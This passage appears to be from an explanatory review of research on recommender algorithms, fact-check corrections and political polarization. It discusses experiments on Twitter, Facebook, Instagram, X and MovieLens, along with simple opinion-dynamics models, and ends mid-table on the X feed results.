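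The averages of 0.11 and 0.39 are both in the direction of corrections helping, so neither is a backfire. The size of the benefit is less certain. *Debunking*, an earlier meta-analysis, found much larger benefits of 1.14 to 1.33 SD, but Nyhan cautions that effects are smaller for real political claims and that successes may be overrepresented in published studies. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objects to such averages because they almost always include badly designed studies. A company could not tell from any of these figures how well its own fact-check labels will work.

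*From emergence to amplification* cites two earlier reviews that found no risk of backfire, but it also cites research in which fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation made people more sceptical of true information as well as false. A platform that tested its labels only on false headlines would miss any such loss of trust in true ones.

### Persistent beliefs, fading corrections and growing hostility

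Many false beliefs last, even if corrections usually help. In a 2015 poll, 42 per cent of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Several things can happen after a correction that an observer could mistake for backfire. The invented figures below show belief in a false claim from 0 to 100, and warmth towards the other party on the feeling thermometer.

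| What happens | Belief right after | Belief three months later | Warmth towards other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| The false belief partly persists | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| The correction fades | 45 | 59 | 30 |
| Hostility grows | 45 | 45 | 24 |
| Backfire | 68 | 68 | 30 |

Psychologists call the first problem the continued-influence effect. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* explains that information continues to affect people's memory, reasoning and decisions after they learn it is false. One cause is that a denial alone leaves a gap in the explanation. Someone who is told that faulty wiring did not start a fire, but not what did, may keep thinking about the wiring. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* therefore recommends corrections that supply an alternative explanation.

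It is also well documented that the effects of corrections fade. After Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, the share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose immediately, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level. Nyhan attributes such reversals partly to politicians and media outlets that keep repeating the false claim after people have forgotten the correction.

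Many people also never see the correction. Before the 2016 election, only 3 per cent of Americans who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. If a false belief remains common on a platform after months of labelling, the corrections have probably reached too few people and their effects have faded. The remedy would be to show corrections more often and to more of the people who need them. A company that blamed the backfire effect would instead remove the corrections.

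An intervention can have the opposite of its intended effect without causing backfire. For example, boosting sleep reminders can do this by retraining the recommender, even if no viewer rejects the message.

### Paying Twitter users to follow the other side

A balanced feed would expose people to opposing opinions for weeks rather than correct a single fact. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of exposure on Twitter, now X. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random group of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month.

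The bot reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and campaign groups on the other side, drawn from a list of 4,176 accounts. Participants did not know in advance what it would post. About 65 per cent of the invited Democrats and 57 per cent of the invited Republicans accepted. To check that participants were reading the posts, the researchers paid them up to $18 more for weekly quizzes on them, and asked about an animal picture that the bot posted twice a day and later deleted.

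Before and after the month, participants rated ten policy statements on a seven-point scale, with higher scores more conservative. The intention-to-treat effect for Republicans was a rise of 0.12 points, or 0.11 SD (p = 0.008). Democrats shifted 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

For Republicans who passed every quiz on the posts, the estimated shift was 0.60 points. That group had only 53 people, and the method attributes the whole shift among invited Republicans to them. If people who read only some of the posts also became more conservative, the estimate is too high.

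The experiment can't show that the opposing arguments caused the shift. Bail and colleagues mention that Republicans may have reacted to seeing more political posts of any kind, or more posts by women and members of ethnic minorities. The bot also relied on prominent partisans, who are more polarized than ordinary voters, and participants may have reacted against these elites rather than their arguments.

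### Offering opposing news on Facebook

For the experiment in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), the economist Ro'ee Levy recruited Americans through Facebook advertisements in early 2018, and 37,494 completed the first survey. He invited one random group to "like" the pages of four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, and another to like four conservative ones, such as Fox News. A control group got no invitation. About 53 per cent of the invited people liked at least one page.

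After that, Levy did not intervene. Facebook's algorithm determined which of the outlets' posts appeared in the feed, and participants chose what to read. About two months later, 17,635 of them answered a second survey, which included 20 questions on issues in the news.

The offers changed what people read, including on the outlets' own websites, but not their political opinions. The groups offered liberal and conservative outlets differed by only about 0.005 SD on the opinion index. Since opposite shifts can cancel out in an average, Levy also checked whether each side's opinions had moved away from the outlets it disagreed with, and found no evidence that they had.

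Feelings towards the parties did change a little. Levy offered some participants outlets that opposed their views and others outlets that shared them. Affective polarization, measured by an index of five questions, was 0.03 standard deviations lower in the first group. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between the parties was 0.58 degrees narrower, or 0.96 degrees among those who accepted the offer, although the thermometer result taken alone is statistically borderline. For comparison, a month away from Facebook narrowed the gap by 2.09 degrees in a separate experiment, and the gap among Americans grew by 3.83 to 10.52 degrees between 1996 and 2016, depending on the measure.

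Most of the difference came from warmer feelings towards the other party. Levy attributes this to people learning why the other side holds its views, even though they found the arguments unconvincing. The effect was largest on a question about how hard it is to see things from each party's point of view.

Facebook's algorithm weakened the treatment by showing people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from agreeable ones, even after they had subscribed. In Levy's analysis, this was the largest single reason the opposing outlets got less exposure. In the control group, only 17 per cent of posts from the two kinds of outlet came from opposing ones. Levy estimates that an even split would narrow the thermometer gap by 3.94 degrees. This assumes that every additional percentage point of opposing news has the same effect and that people wouldn't leave a feed they liked less, but his participants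 used Facebook less when he offered them opposing outlets.

### Why the two experiments may disagree

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* presents Levy's finding on affective polarization as contrary to Bail's result. But Bail's main result was about policy opinions and Levy's was about feelings towards parties, which can change separately from opinions. The two studies conflict directly on opinions, since Republicans in Bail's study moved away from the bot's messages, while conservatives in Levy's did not move away from liberal news.

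Bail's and Levy's results may differ partly because of the messengers. A post by an opposing politician is often an attack on the reader's party, while a news outlet also publishes ordinary reporting. Choice may matter as well. A conservative infuriated by MSNBC could ignore Levy's offer or unfollow the page, but Bail's experiment gave that person a financial reason to keep reading. Bail's team also asked participants to turn off Twitter's ranking so that the bot's posts would reach them. Levy's experiment is closer to a platform making an optional suggestion, and Bail's is closer to a platform making a change that users can't avoid.

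Payment alone does not seem to produce backfire, however. Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, tested a case where they thought backfire was especially likely. Over twelve days, they gave liberals incentives to read six political articles on far-right sites such as Breitbart, and conservatives incentives to read six on far-left sites such as Democracy Now. The 639 people in the treatment group, out of 958 participants, did not become more extreme in their policy views or more hostile towards the other party. Their hostility towards people with opposing views rose slightly on some issues, but the increase disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

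Six articles are far fewer than the roughly 720 messages the bot posted in a month. The number of messages or the use of politicians could therefore still explain Bail's result. Chance could too, since his analysis included 542 Republicans and no other experiment has repeated the design exactly.

Another Twitter experiment, by Di Tella and his co-authors, suggests that the effect depends on the user. People who began inside an echo chamber, a network of like-minded accounts, became more polarized around a political event when the researchers showed them opposing content. People who began outside one did not change, or became less polarized. But the first group also became more polarized when the researchers had them leave Twitter. A dislike of opposing messages can't explain that increase, because they would have seen no opposing posts while off the site.

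*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, which summarized the large replication, found another possible trigger. Some participants said they had become more committed to a policy after a chatbot discussed it in terms of values they opposed. The paper treats this as a response to a threat to their values, distinct from rejecting a fact. On this evidence, corrections carry little risk of backfire, while heavy exposure to opposing partisans may carry some. Facebook's own test of reducing like-minded sources is closer to a change a platform would launch.

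### How simulations build backfire in

Modellers often represent backfire with a small change to the basic rule for updating an opinion. Items within a threshold distance T still attract the user, but items further away repel the user:

x′ = x − η(c − x) if the distance between c and x is greater than T

With T = 0.6 and η = 0.05, an item at −0.5 repels a user at 0.3 because the distance between them, 0.8, is greater than T. The user's new opinion is 0.3 − 0.05 × (−0.8) = 0.34. Without the repulsion rule, the user would have moved to 0.26. A milder opposing item at −0.2 is 0.5 away, which is less than T, so it would attract the user to 0.275.

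With repeated showings, the two rules quickly produce different results. Each time the user sees the item at −0.5, repulsion increases the distance by 5 per cent, so the user reaches the extreme of 1 after 13 showings. If the item attracts the user instead, 13 showings move the user to about −0.09, on the other side of neutral.

The rule can also determine whether a change to the recommender looks helpful. Suppose two groups hold opinions of −0.4 and 0.4, a gap of 0.8. Every user sees 20 items. Those from their own group leave their opinion unchanged, and the rest express the other group's current opinion. A company considers raising the number of opposing items from 2 to 10. The table shows the final gap, with η = 0.05 and opinions limited to between −1 and 1.

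| Rule | Gap with 2 opposing items | Gap with 10 opposing items |
|---|---|---|
| Users always move towards the item | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Users move away beyond a distance of 0.6 | 0.97 | 2.00 |
| Users move away beyond a distance of 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

The balanced feed drives the groups to opposite extremes when the threshold is 0.6, but removes about two thirds of the disagreement when it is 0.9. If a modeller had to choose between these thresholds without data, that choice would determine the result.

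Recent models show the same dependence. In *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), more exposure to opposing views increases polarization when repulsion is the strongest influence. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for Bail's result but calls the match qualitative, because none of the model's parameters come from data. It also acknowledges that repulsion is contested and that the model can't explain why Republicans moved and Democrats did not.

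*Opinion dynamics* accepts that some experiments point to repulsion, but says modellers should explain why it happens rather than just add it as a rule. One reason for caution is that groups can polarize without repulsion. In an experiment by Mäs and Flache, the exchange of arguments was enough to account for polarization, because people who talk mainly to their own side keep hearing new reasons to agree with it. If that is the cause, a balanced feed should reduce polarization by supplying arguments from the other side.

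A model with a single number per user also cannot represent Levy's result, in which feelings towards the other party became warmer and opinions stayed the same. It would need at least two numbers per user, one for opinion and one for feeling.

Bail's result is the strongest field evidence for repulsion, but it implies a far weaker force than the worked example. A seven-point scale spans 6 points and the simulated scale spans 2, so the shift of 0.12 points among invited Republicans equals 0.04 on the simulated scale. The user in the example moved that far, from 0.3 to 0.34, after one item, while the Republicans were offered about 720 posts. Many of them declined the offer or skipped posts, but even the larger estimate for those who passed every quiz is only 0.20 on the simulated scale. A simulated user starting from a distance of 0.8 would need an η of about 0.0003 to drift 0.20 over 720 posts,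 which is less than a hundredth of the value in the example.

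## Experiments on test platforms and with tastes

Several teams have run their own recommenders and asked users directly what they believed. These experiments record people's real reactions to an algorithm's choices. In simulations, researchers have to assume how people react, and in most persuasion experiments, a researcher rather than an algorithm picks the messages.

### Five ways to rank the same posts

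For *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) built a miniature platform in two stages. In the first, 497 Americans voted on 72 short posts, which the researchers had paraphrased from real posts on sites such as X, Facebook and Reddit. There were twelve posts on each of six topics, half arguing for a claim and half against it. Participants could upvote a post, downvote it, or pass if they felt unsure or indifferent.

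The researchers then used these votes to compile feeds for 995 new participants. For each topic, a participant stated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, read and voted on three posts, and stated the belief again. The team published the study again in April 2026 with the same conclusions.

Three topics were forecasts of whether the S&P 500 share index would be lower at the end of July 2023 than six months before, whether that July would be the hottest on record, and whether President Biden's approval rating would be above 44 per cent at the end of that month. Nobody could know the answers, because the experiment finished in June. The other three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity.

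Each participant got one of five feeds at random, which put about 200 people on each:

- **Random:** any three of the twelve posts.
- **Plain engagement:** the posts with the most votes, counting upvotes and downvotes alike.
- **Personalized engagement:** the posts with the most upvotes from the participant's own political side. This is the closest of the five to a commercial feed.
- **Bridging-based:** the posts whose upvotes came most evenly from liberals and conservatives.
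- **Intelligence-based:** the posts with the highest total of upvotes from the other side and passes from the participant's own side. The idea is to show people arguments that their own side neglects and the other side values.

The invented votes below, from 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, show how the last four rules would each choose a different post for a liberal.

| Post | Liberals (up / down / pass) | Conservatives (up / down / pass) | Feed that puts it first |
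|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 / 15 / 15 | 10 / 75 / 15 | Personalized engagement (70 liberal upvotes) |
| B | 45 / 50 / 5 | 35 / 60 / 5 | Plain engagement (190 votes) |
| C | 40 / 20 / 40 | 40 / 20 / 40 | Bridging-based (40 upvotes from each side) |
| D | 15 / 35 / 50 | 65 / 10 / 25 | Intelligence-based (65 + 50 = 115) |

None of the rules uses information about whether a post is true. The first stage also showed that vote counts tend to favour posts that match users' existing beliefs. Participants upvoted 57 per cent of the posts that agreed with their existing belief and 24 per cent of those that disagreed with it. They also voted more often on posts that a classifier rated as toxic.

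### Effects on agreement and accuracy

People can come to agree more without becoming better informed. Biden's approval rating did not end the month above 44 per cent, so the correct answer to that forecast was 0. Suppose two people answered 40 and 80 before reading, and 50 and 70 afterwards. Their answers are closer together, and their average squared error has fallen from 4,000 to 3,700. But their average answer is still 60, which is as wrong as before. Burton and colleagues therefore measured the spread of answers on the opinion topics, the error of a group's average forecast, and the average error of its individual members.

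The researchers drew 10,000 groups of 100 people from each feed and calculated how often a group from one feed improved more than a group from another. In the table, 50 per cent means no difference.

| Compared with | Bridging-based feed: more agreement | Intelligence-based feed: better group forecast | Intelligence-based feed: better individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
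| Plain engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Bridging-based | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

The personalized engagement feed did worse than each of the other four on all three outcomes. Bridging produced more agreement than that feed, but less than a random selection. One reason may be that the bridging rule ranked posts only by how balanced their upvotes were, so a post with 5 upvotes from each side ranked as high as one with 50 from each.

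The intelligence-based feed consisted largely of posts that the other side liked, yet it led to more agreement than either the bridging or the personalized feed. If opposing arguments usually backfired, this feed should have increased disagreement. ROC HCI's *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?* similarly reports that, in experiments that added random items to recommendations, people often moved towards the views they saw repeatedly.

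Burton says in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* that the intelligence-based feed improved accuracy compared with "both random and engagement-based ranking". In the 2024 figures, this is true only of personalized engagement. Plain engagement clearly beat the intelligence-based feed, even though participants rated its posts as the least civil and most emotional.

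Participants rated the posts in the personalized feed as the most insightful, and gave that feed the most upvotes and the fewest downvotes. A company that chose among the five feeds by votes or insightfulness ratings would have launched the one with the worst effects on agreement and accuracy. *Study sheds light on how online news algorithms can skew your picture of reality* (Dolan, 2020) describes a similar conflict in research from Louisiana State University. People preferred a news app that personalized stories to their politics, but the personalization might have reduced their attention to high-quality mainstream sources.

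Burton and colleagues call some of their effects large, but their percentages compare groups of 100 people, not individuals. Averaging over 100 people removes most individual variation, and groups of that size drawn from about 200 people overlap heavily, so even a small difference between two feeds can decide most comparisons. If the intelligence-based feed's advantage over the random one had been equal on all three forecasts, winning 80 per cent of comparisons would correspond to a difference of only about 0.08 SD at the individual level. With 200 people on each feed, chance could produce a difference of that size. The effects varied widely by topic, so some may have been larger.

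The accuracy results also depend on just three events. If July 2023 had not been the hottest on record, the posts that made people more accurate on that question would have made them less accurate.

### From a paid session to a real feed

Participants gave their second answer straight after the third post, so the experiment can't show whether the change in belief would have lasted a week. The effects of corrections, for instance, often fade. Being asked about a belief twice in a few minutes may also have led some people to change their answer because they thought the researchers expected it.

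The experiment left out several features of real feeds that could strengthen or weaken the effect. The posts were prepared in advance, so nobody could write new ones to suit the ranking. Votes in the second stage did not alter later feeds, so there was no feedback loop. All three posts in a feed were about the topic of the question, whereas on a real platform they might be mixed with holiday photos and sports clips.

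Participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and they had to respond to every post. Real users can ignore a post, and their interests affect which ones they read. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), 585 people chose posts from a version of Reddit's popular page. An interest in a post's topic, stated beforehand, raised the odds of choosing it by about 40 per cent, which would raise a 10 per cent chance to 13.5 per cent. An interest in its forum roughly doubled the odds.

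In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, Lorenz-Spreen says an algorithm that enables better discussions in theory has little value "if users just leave the platform". His team paid its participants, so the study could not show whether users would leave.

### Learning about aliens from a personalized feed

The people in Burton's experiment already had political opinions. Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner wanted a subject on which nobody had opinions, so for *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence* they invented eight categories of crystal-like aliens. Each alien had six features, including brightness, curvature and the radius of a circle, hidden behind grey boxes until participants clicked on them. Participants studied 128 aliens, one after another, to learn which features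 went with which category.

For some participants, a simplified version of YouTube's recommender chose the aliens. Its user model estimated how likely the person was to uncover each of six features, starting at 50 per cent for each. After eight aliens, someone who had always uncovered brightness and never curvature would have estimates of 90 per cent for brightness and 10 per cent for curvature. The software used these estimates to predict how many features the person would uncover on each of 32 possible aliens, then drew the next alien from the 12 with the highest predictions.

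The main analysis covered 200 people in five groups. A control group saw all eight categories equally often and had to uncover every feature. An active-learning group chose what to study. The other three groups saw aliens chosen by the recommender and differed in how they uncovered the features.

Of the 120 people who used the recommender, 109 never saw at least one of the eight categories. They also uncovered fewer features than the active learners and narrowed their attention further as the session went on, according to *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* (Dolan, 2025). They uncovered fewer features even though the recommender favoured aliens on which it predicted people would uncover more.

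In the test that followed, participants sorted new aliens and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Those who had missed a category could have given its members an unfamiliar label, but they usually put these aliens into a category they knew, often with high confidence. When people from the recommender groups answered wrongly, they tended to be more confident about categories they had hardly seen.

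Bahg, Day and colleagues suggest in *The effects of personalization on category learning* that people assume the features they haven't uncovered resemble the ones they have. Someone who looks only at brightness might see an unfamiliar alien that is as bright as a familiar kind and assume that its other features match too. They would miss a difference in curvature because they no longer check it. The researchers had already found distorted categories and overconfidence among simulated learners in *How personalization guides (or distorts) learning*.

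The experiment shows a change in attention that led to false beliefs. It does not show a change in preference, since nobody was asked which aliens they liked. The active learners were also free to ignore features, but they made no more errors than the control group. The recommender's choice of aliens is therefore a more likely cause of the false beliefs than the freedom to skip features.

The evidence for distorted beliefs is moderate. Each combination of group and category arrangement had only 20 people. Bahg and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference between groups with how well they fit no difference. On their main measure, which accounts for the kinds of mistakes people made, the data favoured worse learning in the recommender groups by a factor of about 4 to 30. On the share of correct answers, three of the six comparisons were inconclusive.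 A separate task, in which people judged whether two aliens belonged together, showed no reliable harm. In a third arrangement of categories, which the main article leaves out, the control group also confused similar categories and did about as badly as the other groups.

Overconfidence may also depend on whether people know that a feed is selective. The participants who learned about aliens did not know how much the recommender had left out. In *When Personalization Backfires*, Zhong and Deng showed 200 people identical reviews, described either as a summary of all reviews or as filtered to their preferences. Describing the reviews as filtered made people less confident in their decisions, because they wondered what was missing.

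People learning about a real subject can also look things up or ask a friend, and they may care more about being right. ScienceBlog's *Recommendation Algorithms Change How You Learn, Not Just What You See* describes the participants as students earning course credit, who had little reason to explore aliens beyond what the task required.

### Seeing a film and learning about it

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) reports a six-month experiment on MovieLens that involved real choices. The researchers worked with members of the group that runs MovieLens, a non-commercial website where people rate films they have watched and get predictions of how they would rate others. The site doesn't show the films themselves. Its home page displays eight "top picks", each with a predicted rating for that user.

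A recommendation can remind someone that a film exists, and it can also tell them that they will probably enjoy it. To separate these effects, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings for each user. They went down the list three films at a time and randomly put one into each of three sets:

- **Control:** films that appeared neither among the top picks nor in the researchers' surveys.
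- **Exposure only:** films that could appear in surveys, which showed the title and poster but no predicted rating.
- **Recommendation:** films that could appear in the surveys and also among the top picks, with their predicted ratings.

The surveys asked users what rating they expected to give a film and how sure they were. Since the three sets had similar predicted ratings, later differences in viewing should come from how the site presented the films.

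The 1,006 users in the main analysis watched about 12 of every 1,000 films in the control set, 14 in the exposure-only set and 30 in the recommendation set. Exposure alone therefore accounts for about a ninth of the increase. But top picks could reappear on later visits, so some of the rest may come from users seeing a film more often rather than learning more about it.

The surveys support the idea that users learned something. When users had been unsure about a film, recommending it made them more certain and moved their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. These effects remained after the researchers accounted for visits to the film's information page. Recommendations also raised the rate of those visits from 1.2 to 5.7 per cent, while exposure alone made no difference. The researchers may have underestimated the effect on beliefs, because they could measure it only for films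 that users had not yet watched.

These users changed their beliefs about how much they would enjoy a film, but not necessarily their preferences. A person who expected to dislike westerns may watch a recommended one and find they were wrong about their own taste. On average, users' expected ratings matched the ratings they gave after watching, which suggests their expectations were generally reasonable.

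A belief of this kind can still affect what people watch later. Aridor and colleagues found evidence that watching one film made users more certain about similar films, and certainty made them more likely to watch a film. A recommender could therefore steer someone towards more similar films without changing their taste, and even without updating its user model. The researchers found no evidence that a recommendation alone affected beliefs about similar films.

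The participants were experienced users who had each rated more than 100 films. The researchers invited 4,572 people and 1,452 enrolled, so those who took part may have been unusually interested in recommendations. The site earned nothing from their choices, which also gave them good reason to trust it. People might discount a prediction from a company that profits when they watch, and they might learn less from a political post, which usually comes without an estimate of its quality.

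### Ratings that follow the prediction

Aridor and colleagues treated a user's rating after watching a film as its true quality for that user. Older experiments suggest that a displayed prediction can influence that rating too. In 2003, Dan Cosley and colleagues asked MovieLens users to rate films again while the site displayed predictions, some deliberately too high or too low. The new ratings moved towards the displayed numbers. In 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues reported a similar effect on ratings people gave a television show straight after watching it, so fading memories can't fully explain the effect.

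Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from a number they have seen and don't adjust far enough from it. The experiments show that the preferences people reported changed, but not that people enjoyed the show more or less, or that they would choose differently next time. Someone unsure whether to give three stars or four may just choose the number on the screen.

Even so, a false rating can affect later recommendations. Suppose someone would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but gives it 3.4 because the site predicted 4. The prediction's measured error is 0.6 stars instead of 1, so the recommender seems more accurate than it is. The 3.4 then becomes training data, and the system may recommend more films of a kind the person only moderately likes.

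Asking users whether a prediction influenced them may not reveal its effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, which did not study recommenders, people worked with either an accurate or a biased algorithm. The biased algorithm worsened their judgements as much as the accurate one improved them, but people reported being influenced less by the biased one.

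## Experiments that switch a live feed algorithm on or off

People used Burton's test platform for only one paid session, and MovieLens carries no political posts, so neither can show how a commercial feed affects users' politics over weeks or months. To study this, researchers have changed the ranking for randomly chosen users of Facebook, Instagram and X and then surveyed them. Removing parts of the Facebook and Instagram feeds, such as the algorithm or reshared posts, did not measurably change users' political attitudes. On X, another team also switched the algorithm on for users who had not been using it, and their views on current politics became more conservative.

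### A chronological feed during the 2020 election

Academics and researchers from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, jointly designed a series of experiments for the 2020 US presidential election. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it had no right to block results. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, who called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had limited the researchers' independence by setting the agenda.

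About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part in a test of a chronological feed, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). From late September to late December, a random group saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the standard ranking. The researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce polarization but leave people less informed and less politically active.

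The table shows roughly how the feeds differed. The figures for the chronological feed come from applying the percentage changes in NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) to the average shares it reports.

| Share of the feed | Facebook, standard | Facebook, chronological | Instagram, standard | Instagram, chronological |
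|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% | no decrease |

On Facebook, switching to a chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8 per cent. Nobody had designed the feed to do this, and some critics of ranking had recommended chronological feeds to calm political division. The rise probably happened because chronological order removes every ranking rule, including any that push unreliable sources down the feed.

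The chronological group also spent less time on the platform. The standard group spent 73 per cent more time there than the average monthly user in the US, and the chronological group spent 37 per cent more, which is about a fifth less than the standard group. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion, the chronological group saw about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources in total than the standard group, rather than two thirds more. Some of the time they saved went to other apps, since Iyer reports increases of 36 per cent on TikTok and 20 per cent on YouTube.

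Despite the extra untrustworthy content and the drop in incivility, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, disagreement on issues, political knowledge or political participation after up to three months.

### Feeds without reshares

In another experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users, the researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds to test whether limiting viral, inflammatory content would reduce polarization. Those people saw 30.6 per cent less content from untrustworthy sources, but the amount of political news they saw also fell by more than half. Their time on Facebook fell by about 5 per cent.

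Polarization did not measurably change, but participants without reshares knew less about the news. Lead researcher Andrew Guess, quoted by Princeton SPIA, says reshares carry more content from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so on balance people are better informed with them. Iyer says the loss of knowledge appeared in the average among participants, not in the study's main estimates, which the researchers weighted to represent Facebook's users. The result is therefore less certain for users in general.

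Removing reshares also had the unplanned effect of showing people more uncivil content, according to a report in *Science* quoted in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. The chronological feed had the reverse pattern, with less uncivil content but more untrustworthy content. A company that measured only incivility or only untrustworthy content would have missed a drawback of one of these changes.

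### Fewer like-minded sources

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a third experiment, which tested whether echo chambers on Facebook polarize people. For a random half of the 23,377 users studied, Facebook lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, pages and groups whose estimated politics matched the user's.

In the control group, the average user saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. With the change, the average user saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. The share from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent, while the share from opposing sources rose from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent and the share from sources on neither side rose from 25.6 to 35.9 per cent. People also saw slightly less uncivil content and less from accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation.

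Users partly compensated for the change by becoming more likely to react to each like-minded post they still saw and less likely to react to each opposing one. A recommender trained on those reactions might treat them as evidence that users' taste for like-minded posts had grown, when such posts had only become scarcer.

The researchers measured eight main political outcomes, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims about the election. None changed significantly, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each. For affective polarization, the unweighted sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.02 SD, smaller than the 0.03 SD that Levy found when he offered people news outlets with opposing views. The results did not differ significantly between liberals and conservatives, or between people who saw a lot of political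 content and people who saw little.

This is also evidence against a strong backfire effect from a more balanced feed. For three months, people in the changed group saw about 16 more posts a day from opposing sources without becoming measurably more hostile. The bot that shifted Republicans' views in Bail's experiment posted 24 messages a day, all from opposing political figures and organizations, whereas most posts from opposing sources on Facebook are not about politics.

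Political content made up about 7 per cent of the median user's feed, which limited what the experiment could change. If the share was the same among the roughly 51 like-minded posts a day that people no longer saw, only three or four of those were political. Nyhan and colleagues add that most people get a small part of their information from Facebook, and that it is hard to change anyone's mind during a heated election.

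### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

An experiment on a live platform compares the new feed with whatever feed the company is running at the time. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Facebook's standard feed was unusual in late 2020. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit the spread of claims about voter fraud after the election, and the paper on the chronological feed did not report them.

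Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to count how often Facebook users saw links to more than a thousand news sources. From election day, 3 November, until early March, the share of these views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24 per cent lower. The experiment had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the standard feed than in the chronological one, which is the same gap as the 68.8 per cent increase, but with the chronological feed as the baseline. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of this gap.

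For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the standard feed contained about 59, or 41 per cent fewer. If the emergency measures reduced the standard feed's figure by 24 per cent from election day onward, which covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the figure without them would have been roughly 68, or about 32 per cent fewer than in the chronological feed.

This calculation assumes that the two datasets are comparable, although one counts links to news sites and the other counts all posts from accounts with repeated violations. It also assumes that the emergency measures caused the whole 24 per cent drop. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of false claims after the election could have hidden part of the measures' effect.

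The exact effects and dates of most of the measures are still not public. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them, using a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee on the attack on the US Capitol. One measure lowered the ranking of posts containing keywords about voter fraud. Others lowered the ranking of posts from publishers with poor quality scores, or from users who repeatedly shared claims that fact-checkers had rated false. Meta dropped the keyword measure on 30 November and several others in December, then restored them after the attack on 6 January. The comparison feed therefore changed repeatedly during the three-month experiment.

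Jackson reports that the researchers who ran the experiment stand by their methods and results, and point out that they had urged more caution about the findings than Meta did. Their paper had also acknowledged that the results might have been different if they had compared the standard feed with something other than a chronological one. But the critics were concerned about changes to the standard feed itself, which that caveat did not cover. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* also objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

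The objection applies to the findings on attitudes as well as those on content. If the emergency measures made the standard feed calmer than usual, finding no difference in attitudes between users of that feed and users of a chronological one would not rule out an effect of Facebook's ordinary ranking.

### Both directions of switching on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did not need the company's cooperation. In 2023, X let users choose between a "Following" tab, which showed recent posts from accounts they followed, and a "For you" tab, where the algorithm reordered these posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. The researchers could therefore pay people to use one tab or the other.

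The survey company YouGov recruited active American users in July 2023. About 76 per cent of them were already using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds, offered them $2.50 to stay on it and complete a final survey, and sent two reminders. The average participant spent seven weeks in the study, and 4,965 people completed it.

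This produced two experiments. In the first, 580 people switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and 626 stayed on the chronological feed. In the second, 1,841 people switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, and 1,918 stayed on the algorithmic feed. The table gives the results for all four groups. Effects are in percentage points, and some differ slightly from the gap between the columns because of rounding.

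| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Effect of switching on (95% interval) | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | 80.5% | 78.9% | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | 43.3% | 44.3% | +0.9 |
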